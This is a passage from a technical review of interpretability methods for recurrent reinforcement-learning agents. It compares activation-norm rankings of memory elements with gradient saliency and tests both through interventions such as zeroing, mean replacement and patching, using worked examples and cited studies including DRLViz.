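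An element that never changes can still score highly. Subtracting each element's average over the episode before multiplying removes the constant part of its value. In the earlier 500-step example, if all four elements have a margin weight of 1, the scores become 0 for the constant element, 400 for the one that changes sign, 200 for the one that switches on and 25 for the jittery one. The subtraction is appropriate for explaining why the agent acted differently at different steps, but it hides a constant preference for one action.

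### When signed sums cancel

Suppose one element has a margin weight of 2 for right over left. Its value is 0.8 at each of 50 right turns and -0.8 at each of 50 left turns, so it supports the correct action every time.

| Summed quantity | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of right over left | 200 | 200 |
| Gradient of chosen action over the other | 0 | 200 |
| Value × gradient, right over left | 0 | 160 |
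| Value × gradient, chosen action over the other | 160 | 160 |

Two of the signed sums are zero, although the element helped determine all 100 turns. The signed sum in the bottom row is the useful one because it measures how much the element supported the actions the agent took. Positive and negative contributions can still cancel in this sum if an element supports some choices and opposes others. Summing them separately shows how much the element did of each, whereas absolute values show only how large the contributions were.

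### Which steps to include

A sum over all steps also weights decisions by how long they last. In one DRLViz episode, the agent repeated the action "right" for almost 15 steps to get out of a dead end. This is arguably one decision, but the sum counts it once per step. In a T-Maze, the decision that matters takes one step. If the cue element adds 1.6 to the margin at the junction and nothing at the other 99 steps, its average contribution is 0.016, less than that of an element that adds 0.1 at every step.

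One remedy is to score only a window around an event, such as the ten steps before a pickup. The window should start early enough to include activity that precedes the event, since the two flags that one expert linked to the health pack became active four steps before the agent reached it. The analyst should choose the window before looking at the scores, because with 128 elements and hundreds of possible windows, some element will stand out by chance.

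Whichever window is chosen, a ranking of elements can't reveal that important information is missing from the memory. The same agent later returned to its dead end, and the expert concluded that it hadn't stored the location.

### Normalising each step

Dividing the scores at each step by the largest score at that step stops steps where the policy is uncertain from dominating the episode's score. To make maps for their GRU planner, Xiao and colleagues multiply the attention gradients described earlier by the attention itself, keep only the positive products, average them over layers and attention heads, and divide by the step's maximum. These maps score parts of the image, but the same scaling would work for memory elements.

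In the earlier four-element example, every nonzero probability gradient was about 57 times smaller in state B than in state A. After the division, elements 2, 3 and 4 score 0.75, 1 and 0.25 in both states, so saturation no longer affects the size of the scores. But a sum of these normalised scores gives every step equal weight, so it would also hide a real difference in size, such as the one between a junction where the turn depends on the memory and a corridor where the memory hardly matters.

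Xiao and colleagues present their maps as relative attribution within each panel, and the method works for that purpose. In a task where the planner must carry a printer to a table, the highlighted region moves from the printer to the table after the pickup. The planner sees only the initial image, so the change must come from its memory. But readers can't tell from the brightness of two panels at which step the image mattered more. Dividing each map by the maximum over the whole episode, or printing each step's unscaled total beside its map, would allow that comparison.

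### The memory route and the environment route

So far, each gradient has linked the memory at one step to the choice at the same step. Over an episode, a change in memory can also affect later choices by two routes. Along the memory route, it changes the next memory directly, which changes the one after that. Along the environment route, it changes an action, the action changes what the agent sees, and the new observation changes the memory. For an agent with continuous actions and smooth physics, the effect on the next memory is the sum of both:

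```
dh_(t+1)/dh_t =   ∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t
                + ∂h_(t+1)/∂o_(t+1) * ∂o_(t+1)/∂a_t * ∂a_t/∂h_t
```

where o is the observation. The Jacobian products from the previous section contain only the first term, so an ordinary gradient map of the policy omits the environment route.

Leaving out the environment's response can make a large difference. Suppose a robot steers partly from one memory element, and its observation depends only on its latest action. The memory route multiplies a small change in that element by 0.9 at each step. But the robot also sees that it has veered off and corrects itself, which adds -0.5 to the factor. The true factor is 0.4, so about 1% of the change remains after five steps. Replaying the recorded observations omits this correction and gives 59%. If the environment's contribution were 0.2 instead, the true factor would be 1.1 and the change would grow.

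The DRLViz agent has no useful derivative along the environment route. It picks one of five actions, so a small change to the memory usually leaves the action unchanged and occasionally switches it abruptly. An experimenter can include both routes by changing the memory and letting the agent continue, but this requires new rollouts.

### Separating the routes during training

Some simulators provide derivatives of their physics, which lets a gradient pass through the environment. In *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, Li, Huang and Duan (2026) used such a simulator to study how a policy learns what to store. They distinguish two parts of the training signal that reaches the memory. Representation credit adjusts how the network writes its memory. Closed-loop credit passes back through the physical states recorded in memory to the earlier actions that produced them.

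In their simplest example, a policy stores n = w × s, where s is a physical state, and later takes the action u × n. Earlier actions also depended on w, so s does too, and the product rule gives

`derivative of the later action with respect to w = u * s + u * w * ds/dw`

The first term is representation credit and the second is closed-loop credit. With u = 2, w = 0.5, s = 3 and ds/dw = -4, the terms are 6 and -4. They sum to 2, so each term can be larger in magnitude than the total.

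For the main experiment, the researchers trained a small Transformer to fly a simulated quadrotor along a moving reference path for 32 steps. A Transformer stores a representation of every earlier step instead of a single memory vector. The researchers blocked one kind of credit at a time without changing the forward computation, so policies with the same weights always acted identically. The table shows the average change in final tracking error, relative to a policy trained with all the credit, over 16 training runs per condition.

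| Velocity reading | Without representation credit | Without closed-loop credit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | within 0.3% | within 0.3% |
| Noise of 0.05 m/s | -0.9% | +6.3% |
| Noise of 0.20 m/s | +13% | +16% |
| Hidden | +26% | +15% |

Credit through memory was useful only when the policy had to estimate its velocity from the past. When velocity was hidden, removing both kinds of credit raised the error by 34%. It isn't clear which kind matters more in that case, since removing each one alone in a second set of 16 runs raised the error by nearly equal amounts (20% and 19%).

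The researchers could separate closed-loop credit from representation credit by weakening the gradient to 0.8 of its size at each step through the physics. Removing closed-loop credit then no longer raised the error, while removing representation credit raised it by 34%. In 14 of 16 cases in the second set of runs, the error increase from removing closed-loop credit fell by more than the increase from removing representation credit. The researchers did not reproduce this separation in two other systems. In a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, removing closed-loop credit alone raised the error by a median of only 0.3% even before they weakened the gradient, and training on a cart-pole was too unstable for a comparison.

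Blocking the gradient at every observation, including the current one, hurt performance far more, raising the quadrotor's error by 51% to 107% even when the velocity reading was exact. Most of this increase appears to come from blocking gradient paths that run through the environment and bypass stored memory.

These results concern training and don't show which stored values drive a finished policy's choices. The tasks were short, and none of the policies had recurrent memory. But the results do give a reason not to judge the importance of part of a gradient by its size. With noise of 0.05 m/s, the representation part was 1.74 times as large as the full gradient, yet removing it did no harm. With hidden velocity, the closed-loop part was more than twice as large as the representation part, but removing it did less harm in the initial runs. The researchers point out that a gradient describes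 one moment of training, while the harm from removing part of it builds up over the whole run.

### Attributing the return to activations

The calculation that A2C training uses to update weights includes the environment route without differentiating the environment, and it can be used to score activations instead. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method for language models, called Integrated Policy Gradient. It treats each token the model writes as an action and the correctness of the final answer as the reward.

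For activation i, the estimate of how the expected reward J would change is

`∂J/∂h_i = average over sampled answers of the sum over t of A_t * ∂log p_t(a_t)/∂h_(t,i)`

The advantage A_t measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Its estimate is an answer's reward minus the average reward of a group of answers sampled for the same question, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Integrated gradients is then applied to this estimate, with a baseline of zero.

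A T-Maze shows how the estimator works. Suppose that after a "left" cue the agent turns left with a probability of 0.9, a correct turn earns 1, and the cue element has a margin weight of 4. The expected reward is 0.9, so a left turn has an advantage of 0.1 and a right turn one of -0.9. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.4 for left and -3.6 for right. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

`0.9 * 0.1 * 0.4 + 0.1 * (-0.9) * (-3.6) = 0.036 + 0.324 = 0.36`

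This equals the derivative of the probability of turning left, p(1 - p) × 4. But 90% of it comes from the agent's rare mistakes, so a small sample without any would badly underestimate the effect. Because the estimate again contains the factor p(1 - p), it approaches zero when the agent is almost certain, which is a reason to integrate along a path.

The researchers tested the method mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. In one test on Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features. Zeroing the top-ranked features lowered accuracy on 500 math problems from 63.0% to 28.8%, while zeroing random features lowered it only to 59.8%. Zeroing the top-ranked features also lowered the score on general instructions from 12.1 to 10.8, a smaller drop than zeroing random features caused.

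They also amplified the top-ranked neurons and compared the result with amplifying random neurons or those with the largest activations. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent when neurons were chosen at random, by activation size and by Integrated Policy Gradient, in that order.

| Benchmark | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9, 82.6, 84.6 | 86.2, 85.8, 87.2 |
| MATH500 | 63.2, 63.4, 65.8 | 41.4, 43.0, 42.4 |
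| AIME 2024 | 16.7, 20.0, 20.0 | 6.7, 13.3, 13.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 26.8, 25.8, 33.3 | 27.8, 25.3, 27.3 |

Integrated Policy Gradient beat activation size in five of the eight comparisons, tied in two and lost in one. Several differences are small, and in Llama, random neurons did slightly better than either ranking on GPQA-Diamond. The ablation results are stronger evidence than the amplification results.

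Another test compared roughly the top 5% of neurons with a reference set found by zeroing groups of neurons. In Qwen, the overlap was 30.5%, compared with 9.1% for ordinary integrated gradients and 6.4% for random selection. Using the outcome clearly helped, but more than two-thirds of the selected neurons weren't in the reference set.

Applying the method to a recurrent control policy would require several changes. The formula differentiates each action's log-probability only with respect to the activation at the same step. In a recurrent policy, h_t also affects later actions through later memories, so the sum has to include them:

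`∂J/∂h_(t,i) = average over rollouts of the sum over s from t to T of A_s * ∂log p_s(a_s)/∂h_(t,i)`

The derivative inside the sum captures effects through the memory route, with the recorded observations and actions held fixed. The advantages account for the environment route because they depend on what happened after each action. The environment's probabilities add no term to the gradient because they depend on the agent's actions and not directly on its memory.

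The agent would also have to sample its actions during the analysis. A trained DRLViz agent always takes the most probable action, so the results would describe a slightly different, more exploratory policy. The advantages could be calculated from the estimate of future reward that the agent learned in training.

The path to the baseline is a bigger difficulty. The paper's proof that the scores add up to the difference in expected reward requires fresh samples at every point on the path, because a model with weakened activations would write different answers, but its main formula appears to use answers from the unmodified model. An agent with half its memory might likewise walk into different rooms, so the analyst would have to run new episodes at each point.

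Like a training gradient, the resulting score would measure an element's effect on the return rather than on the actions, so an element that determines every turn would score zero if all the turns lead to the same return.

### Hidden states as value gradients

The methods so far make no assumption about what the memory represents. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* interprets it as a co-state, λ, a quantity from Pontryagin's minimum principle. λ has one entry for each physical variable, which gives the change in future cost per unit change in that variable. In the paper's ideal case, the hidden state is a linear function of λ, h = Tλ, where T is a fixed matrix.

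If this is right, a large memory value indicates that future cost depends steeply on some part of the physical situation. It may have little influence on the present action, because the best action depends only on a projection of the co-state. For example, suppose a cart's motor changes its velocity directly and its position only later. If the co-state is 3 for position and 0.5 for velocity, and the cost of applying a force u is u²/2, the best force is -0.5. The position entry is six times as large as the velocity entry, but it affects only later forces, through the memory route, by changing how the velocity entry evolves. T can also spread either entry over many memory elements, so the norm of one element may not correspond to either physical variable.

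The evidence that ordinary training produces such a memory is weak. The researchers trained policies to stabilise a two-variable model of a neuron, then used linear regression to predict the optimal co-state from the hidden state. For a GRU trained only on reward, the regression explained 87.0% of the variance, about as much as a regression from the true physical state, so the memory might only have tracked the physical state. After the researchers added a training loss that pushed the memory towards the value gradient, the GRU's figure rose to 95.0%, well above what the physical state alone could explain.

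The paper's derivation of the correspondence also doesn't cover GRUs and LSTMs, because their updates are nonlinear in the old memory. The DRLViz agent has a GRU, discrete actions and no such loss, so there is little basis for reading its activation norms as value gradients.

### Hidden states as loops

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* describes the movement of the whole memory instead. Li and colleagues let trained agents solve the same maze or game level repeatedly without clearing their memory between attempts. The hidden state settled into a closed loop, known as a limit cycle, that repeated in step with the agent's route. Across many such loops, similar routes had loops with nearby centres, and the correlation between centres and routes stayed above 0.7 in each of ten dimensions. For a random network made to output the same actions, the correlation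 fell sharply after the third dimension.

They also tested whether the agent uses this structure. They gave a maze agent a memory from the loop for the best route, but kept only the dimensions that matched the routes and randomised the rest. The agent typically settled on the route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they randomised only the matching dimensions instead, the advantage disappeared.

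On a loop, an element's activation norm depends on both the loop's centre and the movement around it. An element that swings evenly between 0.7 and 0.9 has an average norm of 0.8, and so does one that swings evenly between 0.6 and 1.0. An element that follows a sine wave between -0.3 and 0.3 averages only 0.19, although it moves more than the first. The norm is therefore a poor measure of how well an element tracks the agent's progress along its route.

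A large norm also doesn't show that an element helps select the route, because the element's average might be 0.8 on every route. Comparing each element's average across routes would reveal any differences, but the matching dimensions each mix many elements, so there may be no single element that stands out.

It is unclear whether the DRLViz agent forms such loops. The researchers studied tasks that restart repeatedly, and left open whether other tasks produce fixed points or chaotic motion instead. In the four-item task, the walls and items change with every episode, so the agent never repeats a route long enough for its memory to settle.

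## Testing a ranking by changing the memory

The scores described so far are calculated without altering the agent. Each ranking implies that changing the top memory elements will affect the agent's behaviour more than changing others. An experimenter can test this by overwriting elements while the policy runs.

### The order of the test

```
1. rank the elements on one set of episodes, then fix the ranking
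2. on other episodes, replace the top k elements, for k = 1, 2, 4, 8, ...
3. record how the action probabilities change at that step
4. let the agent play on, and record how the return changes
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 with the reversed ranking and many random ones
6. repeat everything on policies trained from other random seeds
```

The test needs separate episodes because a ranking can reflect chance features of the episodes that produced it, such as a maze with mostly right turns. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) takes this precaution with linear probes on a drone policy's memory, fitting them on episodes from 250 environment seeds and testing them on episodes from 250 others.

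Random rankings provide a baseline for the effect of replacing any k elements. A single random ranking might happen to put important elements at the top, but 20 or more give a spread to compare with the real ranking. The reversed ranking replaces the lowest-scoring elements, which should matter least. The same element can have different roles in policies trained from different seeds, so an experimenter should average results across seeds for each policy's top k elements, not for a fixed element such as element 17.

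A convenient measure for a single step is half the total change in the action probabilities:

`shift = 1/2 * sum over actions a of |p(a) - p'(a)|`

where p' is the distribution after the replacement. The shift is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions have no action in common. In the first example, zeroing one element lowered the probability of going forward from 0.56 to 0.28 and raised all the others, so the shift is 0.28. For an agent that always takes the most probable action, it also helps to report how often that action changes.

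Measuring the return can give a different result because an agent may recover from many small changes or lose an episode through one bad turn. *Prism* (2026) reports both kinds of result for agents that play the board game Go and assign each position to a concept before choosing a move. Overriding the concept changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. A separate test replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a certain concept was active (15.4% of positions). The agent's win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100% to 51.8%. But random moves are a harsh replacement, so this result mostly shows how much playing badly in those positions lowers the win rate.

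The experimenter must also decide how long a replacement lasts. A single overwrite can last if the element's update gate stays near 0, but only repeated overwriting will have a lasting effect if the gate is near 1. Changing only the copy of the memory that the action layer reads isolates the element's direct effect on the current choice. If the experimenter changes the copy that the policy carries forward, the test also covers the element's effect on later memories.

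Wiping the whole memory is a useful preliminary test. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), one recurrent agent got steadily worse at a maze it faced repeatedly, until it did worse than an agent without memory. Wiping its memory at every attempt eliminated the decline. This shows that memory carried between attempts was involved, but not which property of that memory caused the decline.

### Deletion curves and rank correlation

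A deletion curve plots the agent's performance, or the probability of its original action, as the experimenter replaces more and more elements in ranked order. A good ranking makes the curve fall early. Suppose four elements A, B, C and D add 3, 3, 1 and 0 to the margin of forward over turning, and the bias subtracts 2. The margin is 5, so the agent goes forward with probability 0.993. The table shows this probability as more elements are set to zero.

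| Elements zeroed | A, B, C, D in order | Average over all orders | D, C, B, A in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.934 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.746 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.463 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Average height | 0.476 | 0.651 | 0.764 |

All the curves start and end at the same points, so only their shapes differ. Each curve can be summarized by its average height, a form of the area under the curve. An average height of 0.476 indicates a good ranking only in comparison with random orders, which give 0.651.

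An insertion curve instead starts with every element replaced and restores them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) uses insertion curves to evaluate saliency maps produced by altering parts of the image. The researchers avoided deletion because they considered it too similar to how such maps are made. The same concern applies to memory, since a ranking made by zeroing single elements has an advantage in a test that also zeroes elements.

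Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Spearman's version, for n elements without ties, is

`ρ = 1 - 6 * (sum of squared rank differences) / (n * (n^2 - 1))`

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, -1 for reversed ones, and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. In state A of the earlier four-element example, the norm and gradient rankings have a correlation of -0.8. Ranking the elements by the size of their effect when zeroed gives a correlation of -0.2 with the norm ranking and 0.4 with the gradient ranking.

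This measure gives as much weight to a swap between ranks 100 and 110 as to one between ranks 1 and 11. If most elements hardly matter, noise in their ranks can hide good agreement at the top. Counting the elements that appear in both top tens avoids this problem. For two unrelated rankings of 128 elements, that count averages about 0.8 elements.

### Zeroing, mean replacement and patching

The replacement value determines what the test measures. In the earlier 500-step example, where the agent picks up an item halfway through, three elements each have a margin weight of 2 and a value of 0.8 after the pickup. The table shows how much each intervention changes the margin at a step after the pickup. Patching replaces the element's value with one from before the pickup.

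| Element | Zeroing | Mean replacement | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | -1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| -0.8 before, 0.8 after | -1.6 | -1.6 | -3.2 |
| 0 before, 0.8 after | -1.6 | -0.8 | -1.6 |

Zeroing has the same effect on all three elements, although the constant one carries no information about the pickup. The constant element acts like part of the bias, so zeroing it removes a fixed preference for one action. Replacing the element with its mean changes nothing, so that test doesn't reveal the fixed preference, just as subtracting the average didn't earlier.

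Patching measures the effect of a particular difference, here between having and not having the item. In the earlier T-Maze example, the margin of left over right was 4h - 2, and the memory element h stayed at 0 after a "right" cue. Zeroing changes nothing in that case. If both cues are equally common, mean replacement sets the element to 0.45 and the margin to -0.2, so the agent still turns right. Patching in 0.9 from an episode with a "left" cue gives a margin of 1.6, and the agent turns left. **Of the three interventions, only patching reveals that this element determines the turn.**

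The donor episode should differ from the current one only in the fact under study. If the agent was also in a different room, the patched value may carry information about the room. Using several donor episodes that differ in the same fact makes the result depend less on any one of them.

### Memories the policy never produces

An altered memory can disrupt a policy even if the altered element plays no part in its normal choices. Suppose two elements are always equal, either both 0.9 or both -0.9. The policy's readout has an intermediate unit that computes

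`u = max(0, h_2 - h_1 - 0.5)`

and adds 10u to the logit for turning right. In normal play, the difference between the elements is zero, so u is zero too. If someone zeroes h_1 while h_2 stays at 0.9, u becomes 0.4 and adds 4 to the logit. The agent may now turn right, but only because it is in a state it never encountered in training.

Mean replacement produces the same mismatch if the two states are equally common, because both elements then average 0. Patching both elements together from one donor episode keeps them consistent.

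With a linear readout, an unnatural combination has no such extra effect on the current choice, but it may affect the GRU unpredictably at the next step. The experimenter can measure the distance from the altered memory to the nearest recorded one and compare it with the usual distance between recorded memories from similar situations. A large effect is less convincing if the altered memory lies far outside the usual range.

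Image researchers face the same difficulty. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) point out that it is hard to remove information without adding some. For example, covering part of a photograph with a gray square might make a classifier more confident that the photograph shows an elephant.

### Redundant elements

Testing elements one at a time can miss two that can substitute for each other, as in State B of the four-element example. It can also miss A and B in the deletion example, where the agent turns only after the experimenter zeroes both.

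The two flags that one DRLViz expert linked to the health pack had similar activations, so they may be redundant in this way. If two elements hold the same flag and only one is overwritten, a GRU may also restore the overwritten one at the next step, because it computes each new value from the whole old memory. Overwriting both together prevents this.

Elements can also cancel each other. Suppose two elements are both at 0.8, with margin weights of 3 and -3. Zeroing either one changes the margin by 2.4, so each looks important, but zeroing both leaves the margin unchanged.

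Testing every combination of elements quickly becomes impractical, since a memory of 128 elements has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three. An approach that needs fewer tests is to group elements whose values are correlated across episodes, positively or negatively, and replace each group as a unit. Deletion curves also replace elements jointly, but they test only the combinations that a ranking produces.

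### DRLViz's half-memory experiment

Jaunet and colleagues performed a joint intervention on the agent with 512 memory elements that collects health packs and avoids poison. They sorted the elements by ACTIVATION, kept the top 256 and multiplied the rest by 0. Each version of the agent played 100 episodes, with these average results:

| Memory | Steps survived | Health packs gathered | Poison vials gathered | Health |
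|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| Top half | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |

The agent with half its memory survived 2% fewer steps and picked up 9% more poison, while the other two measures hardly changed. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that at least 256 of the memory elements are nonessential, and the result supports this for survival in this task, at least when the discarded elements are set to zero.

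The experiment doesn't show that ranking by activation is a good way to choose which elements to keep, because a random half might have done just as well if the memory is larger than the task requires. Keeping the bottom half would show whether the less active elements could also support the behaviour. Comparing activation norms with gradients would also require testing a half chosen by gradient saliency.

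Zeroing also favours the activation norm. The 256 elements with the lowest ACTIVATION have the smallest total distance from zero in the recorded episodes, so zeroing them changes the recorded memory less than zeroing any other 256, whatever roles the elements play. The change may have been small, since most of the 512 elements were gray or only briefly active. Replacing each discarded element with its average would remove some of this advantage.

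The averages come without any measure of spread, so it is unclear whether the loss of ten steps is real. If survival had a standard deviation of 60 steps across episodes, the difference between two 100-episode averages would have a standard error of about 8.5 steps, and a gap of ten could easily arise by chance. If episodes end after 525 steps, as in the four-item task, both versions were also close to the maximum, which could hide a difference between them.

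Jaunet and colleagues describe the task as easier than collecting four items in order. An agent might manage it largely by reacting to what is on the screen. An experimenter could check this by clearing the previous memory h_(t-1) before every update but leaving the new memory h_t intact, so the agent still sees the current image. If survival stayed near 500 steps, the task would be a poor test of which memories matter.

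*What if we Reduce the Memory of an Artificial Doom Player?* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019), an interactive follow-up, presents a smaller agent that has 32 memory elements and collects items in a fixed order. A mask of zeros and ones multiplies the elements before each decision, so users can see how the agent behaves without certain elements, with no retraining. The DRLViz paper mentions that the demo includes several strategies for removing elements, but doesn't name them or report their scores. The demo also uses a different agent and task, so it can't supply the missing comparisons for the 512-element agent.

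### Shrinking the whole memory by 1%

Jaunet and colleagues changed half the memory a great deal. Greydanus and colleagues had earlier changed all of it very slightly. They trained agents with a 256-unit LSTM on Atari games and mainly studied which parts of the screen affected their choices. For this they blurred one small region at a time and measured

`saliency = 1/2 * sum over actions a of (change in l_a)^2`

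Memory has no regions to blur, so the experiment reduced the whole LSTM cell state by 1% and measured the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, memory appeared most important just before the ball hit the paddle. The pattern in Space Invaders was less clear.

This intervention is closely related to gradient times activation. If c_i is the value of memory cell i, the change in the logit of action a is approximately

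`change in l_a ≈ -0.01 * sum over i of c_i * ∂l_a/∂c_i`

which is -0.01 times the sum of gradient times activation over all the cells. Positive and negative contributions can therefore cancel. And because the measure uses logits, it also counts shifts that all the actions share.

Greydanus and colleagues called the results preliminary and warned that the policy might be most sensitive to any perturbation just before contact. One could test this by also shrinking the image features by 1% at each step, or by moving the memory the same distance in random directions. If the effects of those changes peak at the same moment, the result reflects a sensitive moment in the game rather than a special role for memory.

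Later work gives another reason for caution about Pong. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study that converted recurrent policies into small finite-state machines, which have a limited number of memory states. The machine for Pong could choose every action from the current observation alone.

Danesh and colleagues then simplified larger machines by removing branches where the next state depended on the observation. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every such branch without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of actions that didn't depend on the screen. A Pong policy can therefore achieve the maximum score of 21 either with no memory or with memory alone. So even if a policy is sensitive to its memory at some moment, the task may not require memory.

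A fixed sequence could work in these games because they were deterministic. The four-item task changes its walls and items every episode, so a fixed sequence would soon fail.

### Sanity checks with random weights

Besides changing the memory, an experimenter can change the network and check whether the scores change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two such tests for image classifiers. One replaces trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels. If a saliency map looks much the same afterwards, it can't be explaining what the original network learned.

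Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which requires no training.

The maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized several layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they compared absolute values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. Much of the structure in these maps comes from the input, so taking absolute values can make a meaningless map look reasonable.

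The test works well for memory elements if one randomizes only the action layer and replays the recorded images. The GRU then produces exactly the same memory as before. The activation ranking also stays the same, with a rank correlation of 1, because its formula contains no output weights. By this standard, the activation norm fails as an explanation of actions. The gradient ranking changes because it depends on those weights. The ranking by gradient times activation changes less, since an element whose value is near zero rarely ranks high with an ordinary weight.

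Randomizing the GRU as well would be less informative. Element 17 of a random GRU has no connection to element 17 of the trained one, whereas a pixel keeps its position when the network changes. Almost any ranking of GRU elements would therefore change, and almost any method would pass the test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a less drastic option, shuffling a layer's trained weights, which keeps their overall sizes realistic.

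Several replies questioned how much the image tests prove. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input so that it responded much more strongly to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the images, and that guided backpropagation also passed on custom tasks with several objects in each picture.

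*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raised the more basic objection that maps made of random noise do well on these checks, because they don't resemble the originals. A ranking of memory elements redrawn at random each time would likewise pass the action-layer test. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a score is accurate, although failing it can show that the score doesn't reflect something relevant.

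Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports rank correlations after randomizing layers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They found that, in many settings, features from randomly initialized language models received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, and they recommend routine comparisons with randomized models. The same comparison would be useful for DRLViz, because an element of an untrained GRU might also appear to track the armor if it responds to green pixels.

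### Counterfactual tests of game agents

People often draw conclusions about an agent's strategy from saliency maps without testing those conclusions. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

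They then tested three claims by changing the state of the game, which produced proper game images, unlike blurring or covering pixels. In Breakout, saliency maps had suggested that agents learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the wall of bricks. When they moved the bricks sideways, the saliency around the tunnel changed considerably, so the agent's apparent focus on tunnels depended on where the tunnel was.

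In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers held the score constant, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards changed by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from only 0.04 to 0.27. In the remaining test, the researchers moved enemies closer to the player and farther away, which did not meaningfully change how salient the enemies were.

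Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but not for explaining it. They recommend stating each claim so that an experiment could disprove it, and including a salient concept, a learned representation and a resulting behaviour. For the two health-pack flags in DRLViz, the claim would be that they are active because the agent has stored that it holds the pack, and that this makes it look for the soul-sphere.

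If that claim is right and the experimenter activates both flags in an episode where the agent sees the pack but hasn't collected it, the agent should ignore the pack and search for the sphere. If the flags instead mean that the agent has committed to fetching the pack, it should approach the pack. Replacing the whole memory with one from a later step would be a poor test, because it would also change everything else the agent had stored. Atrey and colleagues call such an imprecise change a fat-hand intervention.

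They warn that repeated interventions would work less well on agents with recurrent memory, which can memorize. Their own agents had no such memory. An intervention could leave traces in the memory that affect the next trial. In a simulator, the experimenter can avoid this by restoring both the saved game and the saved hidden state before each trial.

The practice that Atrey and colleagues criticized is still common. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that studies typically make saliency maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. It identifies only two earlier studies that moved towards systematic measurement. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of saliency maps.

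### Interventions on Sokoban and maze agents

Some of the clearest evidence that changing a recurrent memory can reveal what it does comes from agents that play Sokoban. These agents use a network called a DRC, which updates a grid-shaped memory several times before each move. As described earlier, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read planned moves from this memory, then found that altering the memory changed the agents' behaviour.

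They also repeated the interventions with randomly initialized probes. This control has the same purpose as a random ranking, because a large enough push in any direction might change what an agent does. They also ran the comparison on other DRC agents, including one that updates its memory nine times per move. Testing several designs makes it less likely that a result depends on one network's quirks.

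*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that changing the plan in a DRC's hidden state changes the agent's actions. It introduces a more precise intervention that works on any level and can alter any step of the plan. An experimenter can therefore test whether the agent makes a particular predicted move, which is stricter than checking whether its behaviour changes at all. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) then examines the network's weights and its activations over time to work out how it constructs the plan.

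These experiments target patterns that a probe has identified, and such a pattern may span many memory elements. A ranking of single elements could miss it if each element contributes only a little.

Li and colleagues also changed combinations of elements in the maze experiment described earlier. They converted the hidden state into dimensions that each combine several elements, changed some of these dimensions, and converted the result back. The complete memory from the loop for the best route helped the agent about as much as the version that kept only the matching dimensions. The same procedure can test a ranking of directions in memory, with random directions as the control.

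## Studies that set activation size against gradients

No published study seems to have ranked a recurrent policy's hidden state by both activation norm and gradient saliency, then changed the memory to test the two rankings. Jaunet and colleagues preferred norms without running such a test, and their half-memory experiment involved only the norm. The closest comparisons come from studies of image classifiers, language models and reinforcement-learning agents without recurrent memory.

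### Removing units from recurrent networks

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) removed units from a recurrent language model to find which ones it needs to match verbs to singular or plural subjects, though its aim was not to compare these two scores. Removing either of just two units consistently reduced performance on the harder sentences to about chance. One unit's removal had a significant effect only when the subject was plural, and the other's only when it was singular. This is another reason to rank a policy's memory elements on several kinds of episode.

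*Slower is Better* (2021) tested ranking units by when they reset, in a 128-unit LSTM that the researchers had modified to forget more slowly. Removing the units that reset latest lowered accuracy more than removing random units. This supports ranking units by how long they hold information, which neither activation size nor a one-step gradient measures.

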